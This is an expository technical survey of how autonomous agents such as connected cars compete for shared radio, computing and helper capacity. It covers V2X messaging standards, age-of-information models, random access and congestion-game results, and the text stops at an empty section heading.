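# Competition among AI agents for shared sensing and communication capacity

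## What agents share, and how a shortage reaches their decisions

At a crowded junction, a hundred cars each broadcast their position, speed and heading between one and ten times a second, all on one radio channel. When two transmit at once, their signals overlap and a third car may decode neither. If one of the two is hidden behind a lorry, the third car has to rely on an old position for it, and may brake too late or unnecessarily.

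The cars are agents, meaning systems that sense, decide and act with little or no human input. Robotaxis, radios that learn which frequency to use, and language-model assistants are agents too, and they also draw on capacity that others use at the same time. The trouble at the junction can arise even if nothing malfunctions and every car has passed every test on its own. Testing systems individually is the norm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* of February 2025 criticizes developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact.

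Five kinds of shared capacity matter most:

| Shared capacity | Everyday example | What a shortage looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Radio channel | Cars at a junction broadcasting their positions | Signals overlap and receivers decode neither |
| Sensing band | Radars on oncoming cars, all transmitting at similar frequencies | A foreign signal hides a real echo or passes for one |
| Computing | Thousands of office assistants calling one language-model service on Monday morning | Requests wait, or the service refuses them |
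| Data source | Shopping programs querying one airline's fare database | Replies slow down, or the site blocks further queries |
| Human helpers | Driverless cars asking a small remote-assistance team how to get past a roadblock | Cars stand still until a person is free |

The harm from excess demand depends on the resource. Two simultaneous transmissions on a radio channel can corrupt each other, which wastes the airtime they used. A computing service or a team of people usually queues the second request, so both users get an answer, but one gets it late.

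Contention occurs when several agents try to use the same capacity at the same moment. It can happen even on a nearly empty channel. For example, two cars on a country road at night start transmitting in the same millisecond and both messages fail, but the next two get through. Congestion is a state in which demand is so high that added use delays, damages or displaces the use of others. At the junction in rush hour, one more sender makes other agents' messages fail more often. This harm is an externality, because the new sender imposes it on others and does not bear it itself. A van whose radio sends ten messages a second when three would do incurs no penalty for the other seven. Receivers do not acknowledge these broadcasts, so the van's software also has no direct sign that it has made a neighbour's message fail.

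### Vehicle-to-everything radio

Vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, is the direct exchange of radio messages between vehicles, roadside units and other road users, with no cell tower in between. The US Federal Communications Commission's order *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), which set its rules for the technology, describes vehicles communicating this way with other vehicles, roadside equipment, pedestrians and cyclists.

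The basic message that vehicles share is the awareness message, a short broadcast of the sender's position, speed and heading. *Know What, Know Why* (2025) describes the American version, the Basic Safety Message (BSM), and the European one, the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM). ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, sets the European timing rules in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026). A car sends between one and ten messages a second. Within those limits, it sends a new message once it has moved more than 4 metres, turned by more than 4 degrees or changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second since the last one. A car at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.29 seconds, so it sends three or four messages a second. At 130 km/h it sends up to nine, and at a red light it sends one. Traffic jams therefore partly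 limit their own load on the channel, because closely packed cars usually move slowly and send fewer messages each. When the channel is busy, congestion control can also increase the minimum gap between messages to as much as one second.

The receiving vehicle compares the sender's state with its own, estimates the risk of a collision and, if necessary, warns the driver. It may also store the message in a local map of its surroundings. It does not pass the message on, because the ETSI rules allow only a single hop. A car that misses a message has to wait for the next one.

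Awareness messages are the first phase of a three-phase plan summarized in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026). In this phase, vehicles share their positions and send warnings about events such as roadworks or a recent accident. In the second, they share lists of the objects their sensors detect, using collective perception messages (CPMs). This helps because a car with a camera can report pedestrians and cyclists, most of whom will carry no transmitter. In the third, vehicles share what they plan to do, for instance when merging.

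CPMs create their own kind of externality. If twenty cars see the same pedestrian, all twenty may report her. Lyu, Noor-A-Rahim and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception* that some repetition makes the system more robust, but too much overloads the channel, leaves less room for new or critical information, and adds delay.

Two families of radio carry all this. The Wi-Fi-based one rests on a 2010 standard called IEEE 802.11p; Europe's version is called ITS-G5 and the American one DSRC. A car using it listens before transmitting and waits if it hears another transmission. The cellular-based family, C-V2X, has 4G and 5G versions. The 5G version divides time into slots and bandwidth into subchannels, and either a base station assigns these or the vehicles choose for themselves after listening for a while. A vehicle that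 chooses for itself can reserve the same subchannels at regular intervals for a fixed number of messages, after which it either keeps them, with a set probability, or picks again. Reservation suits regular messages of constant size, but if two cars reserve the same slots and subchannels, their transmissions will collide repeatedly until one of them switches.

DSRC and C-V2X equipment cannot exchange messages. Todisco and colleagues count more than 2 million vehicles sold in Europe with ITS-G5, the European counterpart of DSRC, while China and the United States are settling on C-V2X alone. The FCC gave American users two years to switch. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, renewed DSRC licences expire no later than December 14, 2026 under that order.

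The amount of capacity available to share is partly a political choice. The FCC reserved 75 MHz for road traffic in 1999 but cut that to 30 MHz in 2020 and gave the rest to Wi-Fi, in part because the services it expected had not appeared in twenty years. Within the 30 MHz, messages that protect life have first priority, followed by public safety messages and then all others. The car-parts maker Bosch asked the FCC to reserve part of the band exclusively for messages that protect life, but the FCC refused.

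### From more senders to a wrong decision

A shortage starts with demand, and simple arithmetic gives a rough limit on how much demand a channel can meet. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (Arockiasamy and Vinel, 2026) assumes two message sizes, one of which is 285 bytes. A Wi-Fi-based radio can send at 3 to 27 megabits per second. At 6 megabits per second, a 285-byte message occupies the channel for 0.38 milliseconds, so about 2,600 messages would fit into a second if they followed one another without a gap. That is enough for about 260 cars within range of each other if each sends ten messages a second, or nearly 800 if each sends one every 0.3 seconds. The true limit is lower because radio headers and pauses between messages also take time, and because no one schedules the messages to follow one another exactly.

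Engineers track this load with the channel busy ratio (CBR), the share of time in which a station finds the channel occupied. If a car's radio detects other transmissions for 40 out of 100 milliseconds, the ratio is 0.4. *Evaluating Redundancy Mitigation in Vulnerable Road User Awareness Messages for Bicycles* (2025) uses this definition, which comes from a European standard. For cellular-based radios, the ratio is instead the share of subchannels whose power exceeds a threshold. Todisco and colleagues set this threshold at −88 dBm, while *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) uses −94 dBm, a quarter of the power. The same traffic can produce a higher ratio with the lower threshold, so ratios from different studies are not always directly comparable.

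As the load grows, it causes collisions or queues. Two radios can both detect an idle channel and transmit at once, or two cars can choose the same subchannel. In a computing service, requests queue instead, and if the wait is long enough, a shopping assistant gives up or gets its answer after the offer has expired.

A shortage of radio channel capacity usually results in lost messages, but congestion is only one reason for losses. *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing* (2026) also notes that signals fade with distance and behind obstacles, and that a V2X radio cannot receive while it is transmitting. In the paper's model, the chance of reception depends on the distance to the sender and the busy ratio at the receiver. Some messages are never sent, because congestion control makes a sender drop them once it exceeds its channel allowance.

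The packet delivery ratio is the share of sent messages that the intended receivers decode. If a car sends 50 messages and the van behind it decodes 40, the ratio is 80%. Arockiasamy and Vinel compute it separately for each sender. Todisco and colleagues use a similar measure, the packet reception ratio, which is the fraction of all vehicles at a given distance from the sender that decode the message.

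Neither ratio shows how the losses are spread over time. Ten losses in 50 could be every fifth message, which hardly matters, or ten in a row, which at one message every 0.3 seconds leaves the van without updates for more than three seconds. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* calls the bad case a "wireless blind spot" and counts how often two vehicles within 100 metres receive nothing from each other during an observation window.

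Lost and late messages both leave the receiver with old information, and the age of information puts the two on one scale. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define it as

Δ(t) = t − u(t),

where t is the present time and u(t) is the moment at which the source generated the newest update that has arrived. The idea grew out of work on vehicle safety messages. Suppose a car sends every 0.3 seconds and each message takes 0.02 seconds to arrive. At each arrival the age drops to 0.02 seconds, and then it climbs, one second per second, to 0.32 just before the next arrival. Plotted over time it looks like the teeth of a saw. If two messages in a row fail, the climb goes on to 0.92 seconds. The height of a tooth, which Yates and colleagues call the peak age, equals the delay of the last delivered message plus the gap until the next delivery: 0.02 plus 0.9.

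*Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes latency, the delay of a packet, from age, which describes how old the decision-maker's information is. In the example, every message that arrives does so within 0.02 seconds, so latency would look excellent. A receiving car can calculate the age if the clocks agree, because ETSI requires each vehicle's message to include the time at which the sender determined its position.

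Old information does harm when the situation has changed since it was sent. If the sender keeps a steady 50 km/h, a receiver can project its position forward by a second and be nearly right. But suppose the channel is so busy that congestion control limits the sender to one message a second, and the sender starts braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, just after a message. A second later, a receiver that assumes constant speed places the sender 3 metres too far along the road and overestimates its speed by about 22 km/h. Without this limit, the braking would have triggered new messages within about a tenth of a second.

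The opposite error is excessive caution. A designer may treat silence as a sign of danger, so that every gap in the messages makes the car slow down or stop. A driverless car that waits in its lane because it cannot reach a human helper is following its own safety rules, but it also blocks the lane, and the driverless cars behind it may soon need help too.

The effects of a shortage can stop at any step before they reach a decision. If one message is lost, the next may arrive in time, or the receiver's own camera may detect the braking car. A high busy ratio or a low delivery ratio therefore does not prove that agents made bad decisions.

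### Congestion and common-cause failure

Many agents can also fail together without any shortage. Suppose a robotaxi fleet fetches its maps from a single server, and the server's disk fails when only ten cars are on the road. All ten stop, and a single car would have stopped too, because in a common-cause failure a broken shared part halts everyone regardless of load. Under congestion, the server still works as designed, and sending half the cars home would shorten the wait for the rest.

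These problems need different repairs. A backup server would cover for the dead disk but would not necessarily relieve a rush-hour queue, which might need more capacity, limits on use, or rules about who goes first. Limits on use would not have helped the ten cars at four in the morning.

Real incidents can involve both a common cause and congestion. An overloaded server may crash, and when it restarts, every client may reconnect within the same few seconds and overload it again. A power cut that turns off the traffic lights is a common cause, but if hundreds of cars then ask a dozen people for help, the resulting wait is congestion. When a whole robotaxi fleet stops at once, investigators can check for congestion by finding out how many cars were calling on the service at that moment and whether it would have coped with fewer.

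### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use a mathematical model to prove what follows from its assumptions, for ten agents or ten thousand, but not that real agents meet those assumptions. Simulations add roads, radio waves and message rules, and let a researcher double the number of cars while holding everything else fixed, but any error in how they model radio or traffic affects the results. Tests with real equipment can reveal what the models left out, though they rarely involve hundreds of devices at once. Experiments with language models show how actual systems choose when they compete, but only in situations the experimenter made up. Only records of deployed systems can show that people or services were harmed in ordinary use, and those records often omit the load at the time, which is needed to distinguish congestion from other causes.

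## How added senders make everyone's information older

The simplest model of a crowded radio channel divides time into slots, each long enough for one message. In every slot, each of N senders independently transmits with probability p. If exactly one transmits, its message arrives, but if two or more do, all their messages fail. Engineers call this scheme slotted ALOHA.

A particular sender succeeds if it transmits, which has probability p, and the other N − 1 stay silent, which has probability (1 − p)^(N−1). Any of the N senders could be the one that gets through, so the chance that a slot delivers a message is

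S = Np(1 − p)^(N−1).

A higher p means more attempts but also more collisions. The derivative of S with respect to p is N(1 − p)^(N−2)(1 − Np), so S is highest at p = 1/N. One sender then tries per slot on average, and S equals (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. For large N, another 37% or so of slots stay empty and collisions ruin the remaining 26%, according to *Age of Information in Random Access Channels* (2019).

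Suppose ten cars share the channel and each transmits in a given slot with probability p = 0.1, the best value for ten cars. About 39% of slots deliver a message, and each car waits 26 slots on average between its successes. If forty more cars join and all fifty use p = 0.1, only 3% of slots deliver a message, and the mean wait grows almost seventyfold, to about 1,750 slots. If a slot lasts 0.38 milliseconds, long enough for a 285-byte message, the wait grows from 10 milliseconds to 0.66 seconds. Each added car makes every other car's wait 11% longer, and these increases compound.

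If all fifty cars lower p to 1/50, the success rate recovers to 37% and the mean wait drops to about 135 slots, or 51 milliseconds. This prevents the collapse, but each car still waits five times as long as it did among ten, because fifty cars share roughly the same number of successes. Each further car adds about 2.7 slots to everyone's wait.

*Adaptive Contention-based Random Access for Uplink Reporting in 3GPP Ambient IoT Networks* (2026) shows a similar contrast for small devices that a network polls for reports. Without any adjustment, the polling rounds needed to hear from every device grew exponentially with the number of devices. Adjusting the chance of sending to the number of devices kept the channel from saturating, but collisions remained frequent.

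The longer a sender waits between successes, the older its information gets. Kaul and Yates (2017) showed in *Status Updates Over Unreliable Multiaccess Channels* that a sender with success probability γ per slot has an average age of 1/2 + 1/γ slots, which is about 135 for the fifty well-tuned cars. If the fifty took turns perfectly, the average age would be 26. For large networks, the ratio of the first age to the second approaches 2e, or about 5.4. The factor e comes from wasted slots, and the factor 2 comes from irregular gaps between successes. When senders take turns, all gaps are equal and the average age is about half a gap. Random gaps vary in length, and a moment picked at random is more likely to fall in a long one.

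Taking turns normally requires a scheduler. Some newer schemes approximate it without one by having each sender stay silent after a successful transmission until the age of its information reaches a threshold. *Self-Adaptive Threshold ALOHA* (Topbas, Li and Ceran, 2026) gives the average age under two earlier schemes of this kind as 1.36N and 1.42N slots for N senders, about half that of ordinary random access. The paper's own scheme settles into perfect turn-taking after about 1,000 slots with 100 senders, but every sender has to know the starting state of the whole network.

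*AFRA* (Tan and Liu, 2026) describes a scheme in which a robot transmits when the age of its information reaches a threshold and, if the transmission fails, retries once in a randomly chosen later slot. Eventually each robot has a slot to itself. In simulations of 100 robots over 10,000 slots, the average age was 78 slots, compared with 50.5 if the robots took perfect turns and 105 to 154 under older threshold schemes. The scheme depends on an access point that confirms each successful transmission, but cars broadcasting their positions get no confirmations.

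### Listening before sending

A radio can avoid many collisions by listening before it transmits, which is called carrier sensing. *Analysis and Optimization of Age of Information in Large-Scale Random Access Networks* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models this with mini-slots, each just long enough for a radio to notice that another has started transmitting. If the channel is idle in a mini-slot, each radio with a message to send starts transmitting with some probability. The others detect the transmission by the next mini-slot and wait until it ends. Two radios still collide if they start in the same mini-slot, and neither stops early, so a collision wastes the time needed to send a whole message.

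Listening before sending helps because each empty slot wastes less time. In the vehicle standard 802.11p, a mini-slot lasts 13 microseconds, so a 0.38-millisecond message spans about 29 of them. Radios can therefore try to send less often without losing much time. Under Chen and colleagues' rules, with many senders and the best sending probability, successful messages would fill about 78% of the time, compared with 37% without listening.

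When a real 802.11p radio finds the channel busy, it counts down a random number of idle mini-slots before sending, from 0 to 14 by default. Two cars waiting for the same transmission to end have a one in fifteen chance of picking the same number. If ten are waiting, at least two will almost certainly pick the same number. Ordinary Wi-Fi doubles the range after a failed message, but cars cannot do this for broadcasts because receivers do not acknowledge them.

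Listening also fails with hidden senders, which cannot hear each other. For example, two cars may approach a junction on perpendicular streets, with a building on the corner blocking their signals to each other, while a third car in the middle of the junction hears both. Each approaching car finds the channel idle and transmits, and the messages collide at the third car.

A message can now collide with any hidden transmission that starts while the message is on the air or up to one message length before, a window of 0.76 milliseconds instead of 13 microseconds. If fifty hidden cars each send ten messages a second at random moments, an average of 0.38 transmissions start in that window, and the message avoids a collision with probability e^(−0.38), or about 68%.

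Chen and colleagues assume that there are no hidden senders. Kaul, Gruteser and colleagues (2011) point out in *Minimizing Age of Information in Vehicular Networks* that a car cannot count neighbours whose messages it fails to decode. It may therefore underestimate the size of the network and send more often, which would make the collisions worse.

### The best sending rate in a queue

A computing service usually queues updates instead of losing them, but queued information gets old too. Suppose updates reach a server at random moments, λ per second on average, and the server processes them in order of arrival, at a rate of μ per second while busy. The load is ρ = λ/μ. If the gaps between arrivals and the processing times both follow exponential distributions, the average age at the receiving end is

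Δ = (1/μ)(1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)).

The formula comes from the sawtooth graph of age against time. The average age is the area under the teeth divided by the time elapsed, and for any first-come-first-served queue that works out as

Δ = λ(E[XT] + E[X²]/2),

where X is the gap between an update and the one before it, T is the time the update spends waiting and being processed, and E denotes an average. With random arrivals, the E[X²] term contributes 1/λ, which is the 1/ρ in the formula. Processing contributes the 1, and waiting contributes ρ²/(1 − ρ).

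Suppose a server takes a tenth of a second per update on average. At a load of ρ = 0.1, it receives one update a second, and the average age is 1.1 seconds because updates are infrequent, even though the queue is nearly always empty. At ρ = 0.9, it receives nine a second, but the average age is still 1.0 seconds because updates wait in the queue. The average age is lowest near ρ = 0.53, at 0.35 seconds. A designer who considered only delay or only throughput would choose the lightest or heaviest load respectively, and at either of the two loads above, the information is about three times as old as necessary.

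According to Yates and colleagues, the vehicle simulations that led to the idea of age, including those by Kaul and colleagues, also prompted the analysis of simple queues. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser published the single-sender formula in 2012, and *Real-Time Status Updating*, by Yates and Kaul, then extended it to several senders sharing a queue. For any one sender, a load ρ₂ from the others effectively reduces the server's rate from μ to μ(1 − ρ₂) and adds a further penalty. If the others use half the capacity, the lowest age the sender can achieve roughly doubles, from 3.5 processing times to 7.2.

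Two senders still get fresher information by sharing one server than by splitting its capacity. Their average age is 5.3 processing times if each loads the shared server at 0.306, but 7.0 if each has its own server at half the speed. Reaching 5.3 takes some coordination, because a sender that sets its rate only to minimize its own age loads the queue more heavily than is best for both.

These many-sender results are approximate. In *On the Age of Information in Multi-Source Queueing Models*, Moltafet, Leinonen and Codreanu (2019) found that the derivation of these results ignored a statistical dependence, and they gave an exact expression. *Exact Analysis of the Age of Information in the Multi-Source M/GI/1 Queueing* (2024) gives exact formulas for processing times with any distribution, and the distribution can differ between senders.

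Processing the newest update first works very well for a single sender. If each new update replaces the one being processed, the age at ρ = 0.9 falls from 10.2 processing times to 2.1. With many senders the advantage disappears, because one sender's update can replace another's. In *The Age of Information*, Yates and Kaul (2016) found that with very many senders, at the load that best suits a first-come-first-served queue, replacement makes information twice as old as it would be in that queue. They also found that the best achievable age in a queue approaches N/μ, so it grows in proportion to the number of senders.

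The table compares the arrangements. Age is in units of the time it takes to transmit or process one message. The row for listening follows from Chen and colleagues' rules with 29 mini-slots per message.

| Arrangement | Average age with many senders | With 100 senders |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect turns | N/2 | 50 |
| First-come-first-served queue, best load | N | about 120 |
| Random access with listening, best tuning | 1.3N | about 130 |
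| Random access, quiet until an age threshold | 1.36N to 1.42N | 136 to 142 |
| Random access, p = 1/N | 2.7N | about 270 |
| Random access, p fixed at 0.1 | 10/0.9^(N−1) | about 340,000 |

Better coordination reduces the multiplier, but every row still depends on N, so a hundred senders cannot all keep their information as current as ten can on the same channel.

### Age in a network of cars

Simulated traffic follows much the same pattern. Kaul and colleagues placed up to 400 stationary cars on a four-lane road, all within radio range of each other and using carrier sensing. They varied the interval between each car's 300-byte messages to find the lowest average age.

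| Cars | Best interval | Lowest average age | Messages per second, all cars together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 s | 0.02 s | about 1,700 |
| 100 | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 2,000 |
| 200 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 2,000 |
| 400 | 0.25 s | 0.15 s | 1,600 |

Adding cars hardly changes the highest total rate at which they can deliver updates, which stays somewhat below the channel's capacity. The cars share that total, so with eight times as many cars, information is about seven or eight times as old.

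Kaul and colleagues also tested whether a longer random countdown would help. For 400 cars, a range of 3,772 mini-slots should maximize throughput, but the lowest age it achieved was 0.22 seconds, compared with 0.15 for the default range of 15. The longer countdown reduced collisions, but messages went stale while they waited. Ideally the radio would insert the car's latest position at the moment of transmission, but the researchers considered this impractical. *Oldest Packet Drop* (2011) proposes the simpler fix of discarding the oldest waiting message instead of the newest when the buffer is full. This made the received messages significantly fresher when the channel was near saturation.

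The researchers then tried 298 real Wi-Fi radios in an area 20 metres square. With each radio sending twenty messages a second, the average age of the information was about 0.5 seconds. A program that let each radio adjust its own interval between messages cut this to 0.13 seconds. When only 50 radios were left on, the average settled at 0.02 seconds, the same as in the simulation. The agreement is encouraging, although radios fixed in one room cannot be hidden from each other as cars behind buildings can.

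### From age to position error

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) moves 15 metres in 0.5 seconds. If another car last heard from it 0.5 seconds ago and uses the last reported position, it will be wrong by 15 metres, which is the speed multiplied by the age of the report.

Extrapolation removes nearly all of this error as long as the sender holds its speed and direction. If the sender changes speed at a rate a, the remaining error is ½a × age², so doubling the age quadruples the error. The braking car described earlier, which was 3 metres from its predicted position after one second, would be 0.75 metres off after half a second and 12 metres off after two.

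The position error at half a second is small, but the same delay can shrink the gap between cars by much more. Suppose a following car is also travelling at 30 metres per second and learns of the braking only from the next message, half a second late. It covers 15 metres at full speed before it responds. If both cars then brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by 15 metres. Extrapolation does not reduce this loss, because it works only while the car ahead moves steadily and cannot predict its driver's decision to brake.

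How quickly information loses value as it ages depends on what it describes. Yates and Kaul note that for a quantity that wanders at random, the variance of the best estimate's error grows in proportion to the information's age. Yates and colleagues distinguish stable systems, where the error levels off however old the information gets, from unstable ones, where it grows exponentially. Gani (2019), in *Scalable Map Information Dissemination for Connected and Automated Vehicle Systems*, reports both position tracking error and information age in simulated traffic, including during hard braking and lane changes.

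### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that the senders are stationary and all in range of the receiver. *Analysis of the Age of Information in Age-Threshold Slotted ALOHA* (2023) goes further by placing senders at random on a plane and letting their signals fluctuate and weaken with distance. On real roads, obstacles also matter a great deal. Boban and d'Orey (2016), in *Exploring the Practical Limits of Cooperative Awareness in Vehicular Communications*, combined large simulations with measurements from three to nine cars at each of four European test sites. They concluded that obstruction largely determines which messages arrive, and that beyond a certain rate, sending more often achieves little. A lorry that blocks one message will probably block the next few too, so losses come in runs and age can climb much higher than a model with independent losses would predict.

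The slotted model also assumes that a collision destroys every message involved. In practice, a receiver can often decode the stronger signal, an effect called capture. Kaul and colleagues' simulation required a tenfold difference in power, which in open space corresponds to a sender about a third as far away as its rival. Because of capture, the simple formulas overestimate the age of information from nearby cars, which usually matter most. Capture also means that an average age can hide large differences between pairs of cars. When the simulated cars sent too often, nearby pairs had much fresher information about each other than distant pairs, though the difference was negligible near the best sending interval.

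In the models, senders transmit independently, but traffic often makes cars transmit together, so real demand is burstier. If a whole line of cars brakes hard at once from a steady 50 km/h, its load on the channel nearly triples under the European timing rules, just when the messages are most urgent. A channel with an acceptable average load could still fail in those few seconds.

Average age also gives every sender equal weight. If the last messages from a parked car and a braking car are both two seconds old, they count the same, even though the parked car is still where everyone expects it to be. Marias I Parella, Ajayi and Cheng address this in *Adaptive Messaging based on the Age of Information in VANETs*, where each car adapts its message rate to a penalty based on how much a message's age harms trajectory prediction.

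## Congestion games and self-interested use of a channel

The sending rules in the previous models suit the group. With ten senders, for example, each transmits with probability 1/10 in each slot. A sender that cares only about its own messages would do better to transmit in every slot, as long as the other nine keep to the rule. To study where a system settles when every agent chooses this way, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. An equilibrium can be worse for every agent than another state they could reach together.

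In a congestion game, each agent chooses which resources to use, and the delay on a resource depends only on how many agents use it. The game theorist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that each has at least one pure equilibrium, in which every agent makes a definite choice instead of randomizing. Let d_r(k) be the delay on resource r when k agents use it, and let n_r be the number using it now. Rosenthal's potential function is

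Φ = Σ_r [d_r(1) + d_r(2) + … + d_r(n_r)].

Suppose one agent leaves resource r for resource s. Φ loses the term d_r(n_r), the agent's old delay, and gains the term d_s(n_s + 1), its new delay, so Φ changes by exactly as much as the agent's delay does. If agents move one at a time, and only when doing so reduces their delay, Φ falls with every move. There are finitely many ways to assign agents to resources, so the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium.

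For example, suppose six agents each choose between two channels. The delay on channel A equals its number of users, and the delay on channel B is always 6.

| Agents on A | Delay on A | Total delay, all six agents | Φ | Who would gain by moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 24 | An agent on B |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 22 | An agent on B |
| 5 | 5 | 31 | 21 | Nobody |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 21 | Nobody |

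Total delay is lowest with three agents on each channel, but this split is not an equilibrium. An agent that moves from B to A cuts its own delay from 6 to 4 but adds one unit to each of the three agents already there, so the total rises by 1. Agents keep moving until five or six are on A. With all six there, the total is 36 and channel B is empty.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 36/27, or 4/3. The best equilibrium, with five agents on A, has a total cost of 31, about 1.15 times the minimum.

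Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any network where each agent is a negligible part of the traffic and the delay on every link is linear, meaning ax + b for a load x. With a finite number of agents, the limit rises to 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) proved this in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, and Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005) proved it independently in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*.

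To prove the 5/2 limit, suppose the delay on each resource equals its number of users, which is n at the equilibrium and m in the best arrangement. The total delay is Σn² at the equilibrium and Σm² in the best arrangement. No agent gains by switching alone to the resources it would use in the best arrangement, each with at most n + 1 users, counting itself. Summing over all agents gives Σn² ≤ Σm(n + 1). For whole numbers, m(n + 1) is never more than n²/3 + 5m²/3, so two thirds of Σn² is at most five thirds of Σm², and the ratio is at most 5/2.

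Three agents are enough to reach this limit. In Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's example, each agent can use two resources alone, for a delay of 2. In the bad equilibrium, each uses three resources and shares two of them with one other agent, for a delay of 5. If one agent switched back while the others stayed put, its delay would still be 5, because the others now occupy its two resources. The six agents above cannot do this badly, because each needs only one channel and all choose from the same channels. *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* (2008) puts the limit for that case at 4/3, even with few agents.

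The 5/2 limit assumes that all agents use the same amount of capacity and do not choose resources at random. Awerbuch and colleagues found a limit of 2.618 when some agents use more capacity than others. Some loss can remain even if the agents reach the best equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, constructed linear games in which the total delay at the best equilibrium is about 1.58 times the minimum.

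These limits also concern the total. A single agent can have a much longer delay, which matters more than the average for a car waiting for a warning. If agents have different options, the worst-off agent's delay can be about √N times the best achievable. In one example in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, 91 agents could all have a delay of 10, but at equilibrium one of them has a delay of 100.

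Linear delay is the hardest assumption to defend for radio channels and computing services, where delay rises steeply near full load. Suppose many small agents choose between a channel with a fixed delay of 1 and one whose delay is the tenth power of the share of agents using it. All of them choose the second channel and have a delay of 1, although moving about a fifth of them to the first would cut the average to 0.28. The price of anarchy is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that, for any delay that never falls as load rises, the total delay of selfish traffic is no more than that of twice as much traffic under the best possible control.

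### When sending is cheap

Random access is a congestion game too, since each agent either sends or waits and the outcome depends only on how many send. Suppose a successful message is worth 1 to its sender. If sending carries no penalty, an agent never loses by sending, so everyone sends in every slot and no message gets through.

Now suppose each attempt costs c, perhaps in battery power. If all N agents send with probability p, an attempt succeeds with probability (1 − p)^(N−1), as in the slotted model described earlier. If that were more than c, each agent would want to send more often, and if it were less, each would want to send less. An equilibrium in which all agents randomize alike therefore requires

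(1 − p)^(N−1) = c.

For N = 10 and c = 0.1, p is about 0.23, and about 23% of slots deliver a message, compared with 39% at p = 0.1. Each agent's net gain is zero, because the ten agents together make 2.3 attempts per slot, and the total cost of these attempts equals the value of the delivered messages.

There are also ten lopsided equilibria, one for each agent, in which that agent sends in every slot and the other nine stay silent, so no slot is wasted.

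MacKenzie and Wicker's *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information* analyses a fuller version in which agents arrive at random, know how many others are waiting, and leave once they succeed. With many agents waiting, the channel delivers −c ln c messages per slot, where c is the cost of an attempt as a fraction of the value of a success. Throughput is 0.05 at c = 0.01 and 0.23 at c = 0.1. It peaks at c = 1/e, or about 0.37, where it equals the maximum that a central designer could achieve with random access. Above that, agents become too reluctant to send, and throughput falls below 0.1 at c = 0.9. Selfish agents can therefore use a channel well, but only if c happens to be about 0.37. A safety message costs almost nothing to send and may be worth a great deal, so its c is close to zero, where throughput is low.

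Capture makes this result less severe, because a strong enough signal gets through even when everyone sends all the time. MacKenzie and Wicker's formula gives one successful message every ten slots in open space, assuming the same tenfold power difference as the earlier car simulation. All of these messages come from whichever sender is closest to the receiver.

### Competing for fresh information

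*Impact of Transmission Cost on Age of Information at Nash Equilibrium* (Badia, 2021) models N agents sharing a slotted ALOHA channel. Each agent picks a fixed sending probability t to minimize its average age of information plus a transmission penalty ct. If c = 0, each agent's best choice is to send in every slot, and everyone's age grows without limit. This happens even though one success lowers an agent's age a great deal and a second immediately afterwards adds little, which might be expected to discourage constant sending.

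A positive cost changes nothing until it reaches a threshold,

γ = (N + 1)^(N+1) / (4(N − 1)^(N−1)),

which is 6.75 for two agents and about 184 for ten. At that point a second, calmer equilibrium appears. With ten agents and c = 200, each sends with probability 0.14, and the average age is only 7% above the lowest that this kind of random access allows. As the cost rises further, the total cost at this equilibrium approaches the minimum.

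The price of anarchy in this game is nevertheless infinite at every cost, because it is defined by the worst equilibrium, and everyone always sending remains an equilibrium. No agent can escape it alone, since no message gets through while the others keep sending. It is debatable how much this should worry a designer. Agents that start with low sending probabilities may never reach this equilibrium, but nothing in the game would make them leave it if they did.

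Saurav and Vaze (2020), in *Game of Ages*, reached a seemingly opposite result, in which the price of anarchy approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. Their agents do not know how many others there are. Each raises its sending probability when its recent average age is high and lowers it when its costs are high, and the probabilities settle at a unique equilibrium. Saurav and Vaze derived the payoff from this learning rule instead of using age and cost directly. As agents are added, the others' influence on each agent's payoff approaches zero, so selfish and cooperative choices nearly coincide. The sending probabilities then stop responding to the number of agents. In the simulations, the average age grew exponentially with the number of agents even though the price of anarchy approached 1, so a value near 1 is reassuring only if the payoff measures what people care about.

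Other models make restraint more attractive. In *A Non-Cooperative Multiple Access Game for Timely Updates* (2020), the radios listen before sending, and a collision lasts longer than an idle slot. All ages rise by the length of the slot, which penalizes reckless sending even without a penalty for energy use. *A Markov Game of Age of Information From Strategic Sources* (2023) lets agents see the current age before they decide, and argues that this is more efficient than fixing an update rate in advance. In *Centralized and Distributed Age of Information Minimization with non-linear Aging Functions* (2021), devices choose among several radio blocks. If they know about all the other active devices, each block goes to exactly one device at equilibrium, which is also the best outcome for the group. With only partial knowledge, the same choices may not be an equilibrium.

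### Predictions that defeat themselves

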